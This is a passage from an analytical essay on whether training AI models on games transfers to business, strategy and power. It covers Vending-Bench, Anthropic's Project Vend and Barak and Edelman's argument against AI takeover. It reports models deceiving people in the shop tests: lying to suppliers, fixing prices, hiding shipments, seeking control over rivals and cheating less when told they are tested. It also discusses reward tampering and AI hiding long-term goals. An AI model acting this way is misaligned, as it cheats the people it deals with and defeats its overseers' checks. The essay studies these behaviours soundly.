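3. After reinforcement learning on the puzzles as well, it solved 29%.

The researchers also labelled each step of the model's reasoning. The model had learned by imitation to try out hypotheses and to backtrack, or give up on an approach and return to an earlier point. Reinforcement learning then made it do both less often. On the maths problems, the number of hypotheses per solution fell from 2.0 to 0.6, and the number of backtracks fell from 0.41 to 0.08. The longest unbroken run of calculating and checking roughly doubled. Maniparambil and colleagues think that as the model got better at recognising the right approach to its training puzzles, it earned more reward by carrying that approach through than by considering others.

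Another version of the training gave extra reward for correct solutions that the model would previously have been unlikely to write. This brought back much of the hypothesising and backtracking, and the model then solved 36% of the maths problems, so the habit of pressing on is avoidable. But it would be a serious weakness in anything like politics or business, where plans often fail for reasons nobody foresaw, and a rising score on the training games would not reveal it.

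### Shopping, customer support and photographs

Creus Castanyer and colleagues cite two earlier experiments that tested game-trained models on tasks closer to ordinary work. In the first version of lmgame-Bench, reinforcement learning on Sokoban (a crate-pushing puzzle) or Tetris improved a model's performance at other games, planning problems and WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model has to find and buy a product that matches a description. In ViGaL, training on arcade games improved a model's answers to questions that combine pictures with maths or university subjects. People do shop outside games, but a WebShop task takes only a few clicks and the buyer faces no competition.

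Duffy (2026) reported a more surprising result in *We Trained an AI on a Board Game*. His company, Good Start Labs, trained Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, on thousands of rounds of Diplomacy, the game that Cicero played. The model improved by more than 10% at other games, such as Hanabi and Wordle. It also did better on Tau2, a test of customer-support conversations, and on AssetOpsBench, IBM's test of industrial tasks such as monitoring and maintaining equipment.

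Duffy thinks that this happened because Diplomacy trains a model to keep track of context and adapt to shifting priorities, which also matter in customer support. Better use of software tools could also explain the improvement. Good Start Labs' *Diplomacy RL* describes a Qwen3-235B model, probably the same one, that the company trained on Diplomacy in December 2025. It played using 12 software tools, including ones for sending messages and submitting orders, and lost 0.1 points of reward each time it wrote a tool command incorrectly. Tau2 and AssetOpsBench also require models to use software tools, so a model that made fewer mistakes with them could improve on both without having learned any strategy.

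That model did not become especially good at Diplomacy either. It always played France, against six fixed copies of Grok-4-fast, in games that stopped after ten phases. France starts with three supply centres, the territories that count towards victory, and needs 18 to win outright. The model's average rose from 3.93 centres to 4.87 during training. Its reward rose much more, from 2.20 to 7.01, but some of that increase may have come from sending more messages, since the model earned a little for each message it sent while players were planning moves, and its games grew from 117 turns to 221. The run ended after 25 of the 240 planned updates.

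In *EnterpriseGym Corecraft* (2026), researchers trained a model called GLM 4.6 on office tasks in a simulated company, with no board games. The share of new tasks it completed there rose from 25.37% to 36.76%, and its score on the retail part of Tau2, which tests customer support, rose by 7.4%. Better customer support after training on Diplomacy is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything specific to that game. To show that its model had, Duffy's company would need to compare it with a copy that had practised using the same tools for just as long on a task without rivals or alliances.

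### Why a correlation is not transfer

*Game2Real-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared how 25 models that can read images performed on games and on real-world tasks. Each model answered 1,000 questions about simple games and 400 about photographs, videos and other real material, such as the steps for assembling IKEA furniture. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.935, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

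This doesn't show that training a model on the games would improve its furniture assembly. The models ranged from small ones with 2 billion parameters to leading commercial systems, which have more of almost everything that helps with either task. The leading systems could therefore do better at both even if practice at one doesn't help with the other.

General ability can also improve a model's play without any practice at the game. Creus Castanyer and colleagues had two OpenAI models play Craftax, a survival game with nine floors, without giving either model extra training for it. With the same help and the most time to think, GPT-5.6-Sol averaged 15.8% of the maximum score, while the stronger GPT-6-Astra reached 51.4% in its only attempt.

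Game scores predict real-world scores less reliably among the best models. In *Game2Real-Bench*, GPT-5.6-Sol beat Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview on all four kinds of game question, by 6 to 25 points, but averaged about 59% on the four kinds of real-world question, compared with about 61% for Gemini. Much of the overall correlation comes from the large gap between weak and strong models.

Liu, Feng and colleagues also ran a small test of whether games can help, in which they gave four models one solved game question before each real-world question. Accuracy fell by 1.34 points on average. It rose by 4.89 points on questions about satisfying several constraints at once, and fell by 4.92 on questions about fine visual detail. One example in a prompt is much weaker than training, so this doesn't rule out transfer. But the test does show that we can learn little from the correlation of 0.935 about how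 games affect other tasks.

### New skill or existing ability?

Much of the evidence from training is better explained by games drawing out abilities the model already had than by the model learning new ones. When Liu, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on Kuhn poker alone, its average over the eight tests rose from 34.0% to 43.4%, which is most of the gain from training on all three games. Its score on a set of graduate-level science questions rose from 30.6% to 37.0%. Kuhn poker is a three-card game that contains no science, so the model must already have had the knowledge it needed for those questions.

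Elicitation would also explain why models with more previous training gained less, since that training could have already drawn out the same abilities. And it would explain why the model tested by Meng and colleagues improved its logic score by 6 to 10 points whichever of the six categories it trained on, with logic training producing only the third-largest gain. If the model had been learning particular skills, logic training should have helped most with logic.

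Some of the gain may come simply from the model finishing more of its answers. Before game training, Qwen3.5-4B ran out of space on 22.55% of its Reasoning Gym answers at the highest length limit, and afterwards on only 6.54%. Its answers also became about a third shorter. Training on maths and code also reduced the share of unfinished answers, so this may partly explain why all three kinds of training helped, but it doesn't explain why games helped most.

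Tests can greatly understate what a model can already do. On *Game2Real-Bench*, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 28.3% in its ordinary mode and 69.8% in a mode that let it reason before answering. That 41.5-point difference involved no training, yet it is several times the largest average gain from SPIRAL.

Some evidence also suggests that models learn something from the games themselves. FrozenLake and 2048 had very different effects, which would be surprising if training only drew out a general ability to reason. The strongest evidence is probably the work on logic puzzles, because Maniparambil and colleagues gave each model 32 attempts at each problem. A model that had only become more consistent would get more first attempts right, but it would solve few problems that it had failed on all 32 attempts before. After the full puzzle training, including the extra reward for unusual solutions, their model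 solved 29 problems that the original never had and failed at only 5 that the original had solved.

Even this evidence is inconclusive, because the original model might have solved some of those 29 problems in a thousand attempts. Part of the improvement also came from imitating a stronger model, DeepSeek Reasoner, so the new habits may have come more from that model than from the puzzles. Maniparambil and colleagues attribute the gains to the model getting better at searching and checking knowledge it already had. Elicitation probably accounts for most of the improvement in these studies, and habits learned from games for a smaller part. Some of the habits that models learn from games are harmful.

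Better controls could separate the two explanations:

- Researchers could test the original model much harder, with thousands of attempts per problem, good instructions and plenty of room to reason. Any problem it then solves was already within its ability.
- They could take the strategy out of a game and keep everything else. A second copy of the model would read the same descriptions and use the same tools, but earn reward only for legal moves. If it improved as much at customer support as the first copy, strategy was not the cause.
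- They could test both copies on something that no text describes, such as a market with newly invented rules and other traders who adapt. Existing knowledge would help less there, though general habits of reasoning still would.
- They could repeat each training run several times. Creus Castanyer and colleagues measured how much luck in answering affected their results, but with one run per condition they could not measure luck in training.

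Training on games could still raise safety concerns if it only elicited knowledge that models already had. Models have been trained on histories of wars, biographies of politicians and books on negotiation, and getting them to apply this knowledge could make them better strategists even if the games taught them nothing new. Games would then be less important, and the main questions would be how much strategic knowledge a model has learned from text and how well it can act on it.

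None of these tests can answer that, because they don't measure strategic success. A maths problem has a correct answer that doesn't change while the model works on it. In Tau2, the customer wants the agent to succeed, and the company's policies stay the same. In a contest for power, conditions change and other people resist. Liu, Yu and colleagues say it is an open question whether their method would work in complex, open-ended settings where rewards are rare, such as the video game Minecraft and realistic robot simulations. Both are far simpler than an election or a company takeover.

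## A simulated shop and a real one: planning over months

A shopkeeper who orders too much stock in March may be short of cash in May. *AutoVend* (2026), a test in which models run vending machines, points out that tests of AI agents typically end with one finished task or sale, whereas a seller's decisions affect stock and cash long afterwards. Running a shop therefore tests how well a model handles the delayed effects of its decisions, which a maths problem does not, and the bank balance gives a clear score.

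Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, has put language models in charge of both simulated and real shops. Its simulation is called Vending-Bench, and its best-documented real shop is Project Vend, a joint experiment with Anthropic, the developer of Claude, in Anthropic's offices. Because Andon Labs designed both around much the same job, they are about as close as anything to a controlled comparison between planning in a simulator and planning among people. The comparison is still loose, since the models, tools and range of goods differed.

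### How the simulated shop works

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests whether a model can keep doing simple things sensibly for a long time, so each step is easy. The model starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to keep a vending machine running. It searches the web for products, emails wholesalers, takes notes and checks its balance. For physical jobs, such as restocking the machine and collecting cash, it instructs a second AI agent that stands in for a human worker. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the model can't pay the daily fee for ten days in a row.

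Another language model, GPT-4o, writes the wholesalers' replies, using real information about each company. A formula simulates the customers. For each product, GPT-4o sets a normal price, the number of sales at that price, and how strongly sales respond to price changes. The simulator then adjusts sales for the weekday, month, weather and variety of goods, and adds random variation.

Suppose a drink normally sells ten a day at $2, and each 1% increase in price cuts sales by 1.5%. Raising the price 20%, to $2.40, would cut sales to seven a day. If the drink costs $1.20 wholesale, daily profit rises from $8.00 to $8.40 even though revenue falls. A model has to discover effects like this by trying different prices. Unlike AlphaZero, which can take back moves during its search, the model can't reset the simulator to undo a bad order.

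The score is final net worth, including unsold stock at its wholesale price. Each model had five runs. For comparison, one person with no prior knowledge of the task played for five hours.

| Player | Average net worth | Worst run | Average units sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 |
| Human, one run | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 |
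| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 |

Claude's lead over the human is less impressive than it looks, because the human got through only about 67 simulated days, fewer than Claude usually did, and much of Claude's wealth was in unsold goods. Of the ten runs by Claude and o3-mini, only one finished with more cash than the $500 it started with. In its most valuable run, Claude kept ordering new products when it could have restocked the machine from its own storeroom.

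The bad runs usually began with a small mistake about a delivery. The model tried to restock on the morning of the expected delivery date in a supplier's email, whereas a person would have waited until the goods arrived later that day. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet announced that the business had closed, reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime, and refused to go on. A smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, checked its storeroom once, too early, and accused the supplier of keeping its money. It eventually gave the supplier one second to pay $30,926.50.

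Backlund and Petersson checked whether the models failed because they ran out of memory for their recent history. They found almost no correlation (0.167) between when a model's memory filled up and when it stopped selling. Some models kept trading for weeks after their memory was full.

### The newer version

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lasts a full simulated year and scores models only on the money in the bank. It also makes running the business harder. Suppliers may overcharge or change the terms of a deal, deliveries run late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. But the models also get better tools for notes and reminders.

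OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the table in September 2026 with an average of $15,515. Progress has been quick. Grok 4.3 averaged $35, and Grok 4.7, three versions later, averaged $10,537. According to Andon Labs, the best models tend to use their tools at a steady rate all year, so the breakdowns that ruined so many runs in 2025 no longer decide which model comes top. Finding good suppliers and haggling with them matter more. The designers once estimated that a good strategy would make about $63,000 in a year, roughly four times what Astra made.

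A low score no longer has to mean that a model can't run the shop. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a year in which Claude Fable 5.2 suspected throughout that it was being tested. The model recalled from the benchmark's published paper that every product has a normal price, a base level of sales and a sensitivity to price. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that complaints were part of the test. It placed orders too small for the bulk discounts, bargained weakly, and finished 12th. Some of its suspicion was justified, since the benchmark's public description mentions dishonest suppliers and refund demands.

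### Claude's shop at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small office shop for about a month in 2025. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. Claudius decided what to stock, what to charge and when to reorder, and it messaged customers on Slack. Staff from Andon Labs did the physical work for an hourly fee. They also acted as the wholesaler without telling Claudius.

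The shop lost money. An employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others asked for them too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes would cost. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large batch and sold it at a loss. Claudius also did not take up a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online. For a time it told people to pay into an account that did not exist. It gave discount codes to customers who pressed for them, announced that it would stop, and was offering them again within days.

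For two days, Claudius also acted as if it were a person. It described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, said it had signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' home address, and promised to deliver goods wearing a blue blazer. It returned to normal after inventing a meeting in which Anthropic's security staff explained that the episode was an April Fool's joke. Anthropic does not know what caused this.

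The follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), reports that the shop did much better. Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 ran it with new instructions, a customer database, a web browser, and a stock list that showed what each item had cost. Weekly losses became rare, and the business opened machines in New York and London.

Anthropic considers requiring Claudius to research prices and delivery times before quoting them one of the most useful changes. A second AI agent, which acted as chief executive, helped much less. Discounts fell by about 80% after it was introduced, but it approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused, and refunds tripled. Some nights the two agents wrote to each other for hours about "eternal transcendence". The second agent ran on the same underlying model as Claudius, so it had many of the same blind spots.

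It's hard to say how much of the improvement came from better models. Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same months, and the staff were getting tired of asking for discounts. People also stayed closely involved. Claudius could not pay for anything without checking with a human, and Anthropic's staff had to rescue it from several bad decisions:

- It was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until an employee mentioned a 1958 US law that bans such contracts.
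- It offered an employee work as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.
- It accepted one person's unsupported claim about how colleagues had voted, and then announced that an employee called Mihir was the new chief executive.

Journalists at the Wall Street Journal gave the AI shopkeeper a harder test. Futurism reports that it started with $1,000 in their newsroom, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke.

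More recent real businesses have had mixed results. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports favourably on the first two weeks of an AI-run café in Stockholm, though curiosity may have brought in some customers. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes a shop with no customers and fast-growing losses.

The newest models have also tried to start companies. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each set up five online businesses, such as one selling funeral programmes and another selling translations. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had $1,000 and no human help, and that unsolicited messages to potential customers were banned. All 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but came first, with an average loss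 of $89, because it spent little. Fable 5.2 made 11 sales and lost about $203 per business, and Gemini made one sale and lost about $256. Few human founders would make a profit in three days either, so I think these results are weak evidence about planning over months.

### What changes when the customers are real

Losing track of the business did the most damage in the first simulator and less in the office, where Claudius generally noticed when stock was running low. People in the office probably helped, because somebody usually told Claudius when it was wrong. In the simulator, by contrast, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet misunderstood a delivery, it looked for a support team that did not exist, and the mistake grew.

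Models invented facts and suspected people unfairly in both the simulated shop and the real one. In the simulation, Haiku threatened a supplier that had delivered. In the real shop, Claudius threatened to replace Andon Labs after an employee told it that its supposed contact was imaginary.

The simulators were a weaker test of whether a model trusts people too much. In the original, a formula stood in for customers, so none could talk a model into a discount. The second version has suppliers who cheat, but only in ways its designers chose. In the real shop, Anthropic's staff kept inventing new approaches, from joke orders to false vote counts to offers for gold bars below the market price. Three failures appeared only there: giving way to customers' pressure, accepting false claims of authority and overlooking an unfamiliar law. KataGo was similarly vulnerable, beating every normal opponent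 but losing to one that had searched for a weakness.

Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be helpful made it behave like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, much of the problem came from Claude's disposition, and a developer could train a model to bargain harder, which later models in the simulator already do.

### Lies, price-fixing and the instruction to make money

The instructions for Vending-Bench 2 tell the model that only its final bank balance counts. In a competitive version, the Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location and can email one another. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compares how recent models behaved. It counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

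| Model | Average balance when playing alone | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price-fixing in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and hid duplicate shipments |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected price-fixing |

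Some of the lies required calculation. Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower amounts. Models also deceived each other. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account of an Arena game in which GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15 for a drink, then cut its own price to $2.14.

According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could break US competition law but later moved towards it anyway. It paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won.

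The behavior closest to power-seeking involved control over rivals. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* quotes Claude Fable 5's plan to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer, in "a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that Opus 5 set itself up as a wholesaler without being told to, and offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

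The goal of making money in these games came from the prompt, but nobody told the models to lie, fix prices or make a rival dependent. Fable 5's plan is a small example of what Bostrom predicted, since control over a competitor's supplies is useful to almost any seller. But the plan also served the assigned goal, so it isn't evidence that the model valued control for its own sake. To test that, researchers would have to make control cost money, or remove the instruction to maximise profit, and see whether the model still pursued control.

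Dishonesty doesn't seem necessary for a high score either, since Astra came first without lying. Good behaviour may still reduce a particular model's earnings. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less.

A model might also treat the simulation as a game in which bluffing is fair, and act differently with real suppliers. According to TechFeed, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs replies that nobody has established that models can reliably tell a simulation from reality. Conversely, a model may behave well in a test because it knows it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For Fable 5.1,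 the same sentence made little difference (57% and 53%).

### Real work at Epoch AI

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested models on its own staff's work, which doesn't involve customers or competitors. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Staff graded the results against the standards they apply to each other's work, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to a model.

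In October 2026, Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. They may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones, so the score doesn't mean they are 65% of the way to doing the job. In a pilot experiment, for example, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try.

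In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Again, none met the standard expected of an employee, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of many benchmarks.

Results in the simulated shop would not have predicted how models compared on Epoch's tasks. GPT-6 Astra made almost three times as much money in the shop as Fable 5.1, which averaged $5,422, yet the two tied on Epoch's work in October. Epoch's tasks call for less haggling and more judgement about which findings matter. Games are a poor guide for the same reason. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling at the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. In the same newsletter, they report that none of these models could yet do Epoch's work.

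## The AI chief executive argument: does skill pay at long horizons?

The simulated vending business ran for a year at most, and the models were ranked by bank balance. Leaders of companies and countries make plans that may take a decade to prove right or wrong. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman argued in 2022 that extra intelligence helps less as plans get longer. They expect AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking and at least parts of science, but doubt that it will have nearly as large a lead at long-term strategy.

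They call a goal short-term if someone can judge the result on its own merits, as with a bridge design, a piece of software or a choice of shares for next week. A plan to maximise a company's value over the next decade is long-term, because nobody can assess it with confidence until the company has carried it out. Designing a bridge is a short-term goal even though the bridge may stand for a century, because engineers can test the design's strength before anyone builds it.

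Stories about AI takeover usually set the AI against people as they are today. Barak and Edelman point out that people will have AI too, so the contest that matters is between AI with long-term goals and people helped by AI with short-term goals. For the AI to win, they argue, two hypotheses must be true. A powerful AI with long-term goals must exist, and in several key domains only AIs with long-term goals must be powerful. They accept the first for the sake of argument and make six claims against the second:

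1. Skill at processing information brings diminishing returns as the horizon grows.
2. People may be able to extract powerful short-term parts from long-term systems.
3. Data and hardware may limit how far AI can improve itself.
4. Reinforcement learning may get an exponentially weaker signal as the horizon grows.
5. Developers will train powerful systems on short-term objectives.
6. Short-term training will reliably produce a long-term goal only if that goal is linked to the training objective.

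### The adviser and the chief executive

Barak and Edelman imagine two ways for a company to use AI. In one, an AI adviser simulates the effects of a decision and explains which measure the decision should improve, for example that selling a product at a loss will raise market share. People make the decision and later check whether market share rose.

An AI chief executive picks a company's whole strategy, and the case for it may be as hard to follow as the case for a queen sacrifice in chess, which can be an enormous tree of moves and replies. The company benefits only if it follows the strategy to the end, so its directors have to trust the AI blindly. Barak and Edelman doubt that sensible boards would do this, and see little to no evidence that such strategies work outside games.

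Claim 2 is meant to help the adviser keep up. If a long-term system found something valuable, people might be able to extract it without the system's goals. Barak and Edelman note that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Physicists needed several scientific revolutions to discover quantum mechanics, but undergraduates can now learn it. They also cite improvements to Stockfish inspired by parts of AlphaZero. But Stockfish's programmers borrowed ideas, which is easier than cutting a working part out of a trained system. A business plan is also harder to check than a proof, because its success depends on what competitors do next.

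In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a human and a chess program consistently beat programs alone. Barak and Edelman say in a footnote that no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, presumably because the human would add nothing. Their argument for pairing a human with an AI adviser therefore holds only if business and politics differ from chess in a way that keeps the human useful.

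Speed could also put a human leader with an AI adviser at a disadvantage. In *AI as Strategist*, Mazarr (2026) had Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini work through strategic scenarios and react to one another's moves. He came to expect AI strategists to trade dozens of moves a day, probing for small advantages, while human leaders watch helplessly. He calls this evidence anecdotal. If he is right, a government that waits for a person to approve each move could lose to one that doesn't, even if a person could understand every move. But a commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay expects people to trust a human with an AI adviser more than an AI alone, and gaining power depends largely on being trusted.

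### Dead ends and the training signal

Claim 4 concerns reinforcement learning systems that receive a reward only at the end of a long series of actions. Suppose each step has a 2% chance of a mistake that ruins the attempt. The chance of surviving H steps is then 0.98^H, which is 45% for 40 steps but about 0.004% for 500 steps, or one attempt in roughly 24,000. A system that succeeds this rarely gets almost no reward to learn from. AlphaZero avoided the problem because it could retry positions and every game it played had a result.

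Intermediate rewards make the problem much smaller. If the system earns a reward after every ten steps, 82% of attempts reach the first one, and an average attempt collects four or five before its first fatal mistake. The system can learn the early steps first and then get further. Quarterly sales can serve as intermediate rewards for a company, although a manager can also hit a sales target by offering ruinous discounts.

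The odds of success also improve if the system can notice and reverse its mistakes. Knowledge from earlier training helps too, because a language model that has read about thousands of failed businesses should make fewer fatal mistakes on its first attempt than a system that starts with random weights. The table uses made-up rates to illustrate how much these two factors could matter over 500 steps.

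| Assumption | Chance of a dead end per step | Attempts that survive 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 2% | 0.004% |
| Earlier knowledge prevents three-quarters of the mistakes | 0.5% | 8% |
| The system reverses nine out of ten mistakes | 0.2% | 37% |
| Both | 0.05% | 78% |

The calculation treats mistakes as independent, but real mistakes often cluster, as they did in the first simulated shop. Such breakdowns matter less for the best models in the newer version, which suggests that recovery has improved a lot. Claim 4 is therefore a good argument against training a system on final results alone, but weak evidence that no system will manage long tasks. It applies best to plans that give little feedback along the way and can't be undone, such as starting a war.

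### Can short-term training produce long-term goals?

Barak and Edelman expect developers to train powerful systems on short-term objectives, much as they train language models to predict the next token. They also expect most of a system's abilities to come from this training and few from experience on the job. A worker reads or hears roughly 2 million tokens a year, so would need 500,000 years to take in a trillion tokens of training data (their essay gives 5 million years).

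Later progress partly fits this claim. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and maths, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is vaguely defined or slow to confirm.

Barak and Edelman illustrate claim 6 with an AI programmer that earns a reward whenever its code passes some tests. Once in use, it also writes the tests for its future code. It could write a faulty test, accept a low score now, and score highly on every later task. They think it would not, because training rewarded each task separately and so never favoured giving up reward on one task to gain more on later ones. Similarly, GPT-3 could make its text very easy to predict by repeating the word "blah" forever, but it does not, because the first few repetitions would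 be bad predictions.

Replies to Barak and Edelman describe two ways an AI might still develop a long-term goal. First, an AI might tamper with the measurements used to judge its work. If its developers discover this weeks later and train against it, the AI may learn to be honest, or it may learn to tamper only in ways they would not discover even weeks later. Second, an AI might happen to acquire a long-term goal during training. It would then have a reason to score well, because training would change the goal if it scored poorly. Its developers could therefore learn little about what it wanted from its good scores.

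An AI system could use superhuman skill at hacking or engineering to pursue a distant goal, even if it planned decades ahead no better than a person. This weakens the link between Barak and Edelman's argument about skill and their conclusion about control.

Some research supports their hope of getting long-term help from short-term training. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed a method called MONA, in which an overseer scores each step by how good its long-term effects are likely to be. MONA trains the system to maximize the score for its current step, without counting later rewards. In tests ranging from two-step tasks for language models to longer puzzles about tampering with a sensor, MONA prevented multi-step cheating that ordinary reinforcement learning caused, even when the overseer could not detect the cheating.

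David Lindner, one of the MONA researchers, told the podcast AXRP (2025) that a system trained with MONA may still seek approval by bad means within a single step. MONA also has the same main drawback as the AI adviser. Overseers can't approve of a plan whose merits they can't see, so if strategies that overseers can't understand do work, a system trained with MONA will miss them.

### Chaos and the limits of forecasting

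Claim 1 has to explain why incomprehensible strategies would not work. It relies on a feature of chaotic systems such as the weather, in which tiny differences at the start grow until they ruin the forecast. Suppose an error doubles every T days, starts at size e, and makes the forecast useless once it reaches size L. The forecast then lasts for:

T × log₂(L ÷ e) days

If errors double every two days and start at a thousandth of the limit, the forecast lasts about 20 days. Measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend it to only about 40. Each extra week requires roughly ten times as much precision, so even a vastly better forecaster's errors soon reach the limit.

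Barak and Edelman claim that economies and governments are sensitive to small events, as chaotic systems are, but not that they meet the formal definition of chaos. They argue that, far enough ahead, the best possible forecast is no better than a simple rule, such as predicting average weather for the time of year. They cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to concentrate on questions that are too hard for a rule of thumb but not so hard that even sophisticated statistics can't beat random guessing.

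Hurricane forecasts are a good test because they can soon be checked against real storms. In *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), the news agency AFP reports that the three-day forecasts from Google DeepMind's model are, on average, about as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Michael Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) compares the model with the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts for the season up to 6 September. DeepMind's model predicted storms' paths better, with errors up to 30% smaller at five days, but predicted their strength only about as well.

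The one-day gain is what the formula predicts for a large improvement in skill. But the 30% improvement came at five days, so better processing still helped considerably at that range. Skill evidently keeps helping beyond the range that the best human forecasters and their tools had reached, so their failure to see further into politics or markets is weak evidence that nothing could. A small lead can also be valuable. An extra day's warning may be enough to evacuate a city, and a trader profits from being slightly less wrong than other traders.

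World events are harder to use as a test because long-range forecasts take years to score. A contest between AI and expert human forecasters over the next few months' news would cover only short horizons. To test claim 1, researchers would have to ask the same forecasters about events a month, a year and ten years ahead, and see whether the better forecasters' lead over a simple rule shrinks as the horizon grows.

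In a comment on Barak and Edelman's essay, Vanessa Kosoy objects that they misapply chaos theory. A chaotic system's starting point eventually stops helping to predict its state if the system stays within fixed bounds, as the weather does. Wealth and technology have no such bounds on the relevant timescale, and both have kept growing for a long time. Barak replies that a simple rule captures the predictable part of such a trend, and the rest is noise in the long run. Complicated strategies are more sensitive to that noise, so he expects simple ones to win.

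Both could be right about forecasting and still disagree about power. Nobody needs to know the price of steel in 2040 to know that money and computers will probably be useful then. An AI could start gathering such resources now, and so could anyone else. The contest would then depend on who gathered them faster, which depends mostly on short-term skill.

### Steering without a long forecast

A helmsman can't predict the waves an hour ahead but can still reach the harbour by watching the compass and correcting the course. Suppose a ship's distance from its planned course doubles every day, and a new disturbance adds a kilometre each day. Without correction, an error of 1 km would grow to more than 2,000 km after ten days. If the crew removes 90% of the error at the end of each day, which doesn't require a forecast for day ten, the ship settles about 125 metres off course.

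Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, describes a similar idea from Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. Ashby held that achieving a goal means keeping many connected variables within acceptable limits. Heylighen adds that in an open environment these variables can combine in too many ways for any computer to examine them all. This seriously hinders a system that tries to calculate a complete ten-year plan, but it matters much less for a system that monitors its cash, allies and legal position and acts when one of them starts to weaken.

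Short-term skill could therefore add up to long-term power. If two companies start at the same size and better weekly decisions let one grow 1% faster each week, it will be about 13 times the other's size after five years, even if it never plans more than a week ahead. This assumes that the rival never copies the faster-growing company and that no regulator steps in.

A commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay applies the same reasoning to takeover, arguing that an AI with no advantage at elaborate long-term plans would choose simple short-term ones, such as hacking into as many computers as possible. Barak answers that hacking is a well-specified task, because people can check whether an attack works. Short-term AI could therefore hack too, and Barak and Edelman expect it to help people secure their systems.

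This shifts the disagreement from long-term planning to the quality of each side's tools. Another commenter observes that people already struggle to make ChatGPT do what they want, which makes it less useful. Barak and Edelman have a good case if the defenders' AI is as capable as the attacker's and does what the defenders ask. But the limits on forecasting won't protect the defenders if their AI is unreliable or works against them.

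Steering needs timely feedback and actions that people can reverse or follow up. A coup offers few chances to correct a mistake, so someone planning one would benefit most from accurate forecasts of other people's behaviour, which are hard to get.

### What Swedish test scores can show

Barak and Edelman also compare the average cognitive scores of men in various occupations, using Swedish army entrance test results reported by Dal Bó and colleagues.

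| Occupation | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (Swedish kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675,000 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046,000 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679,000 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802,000 |
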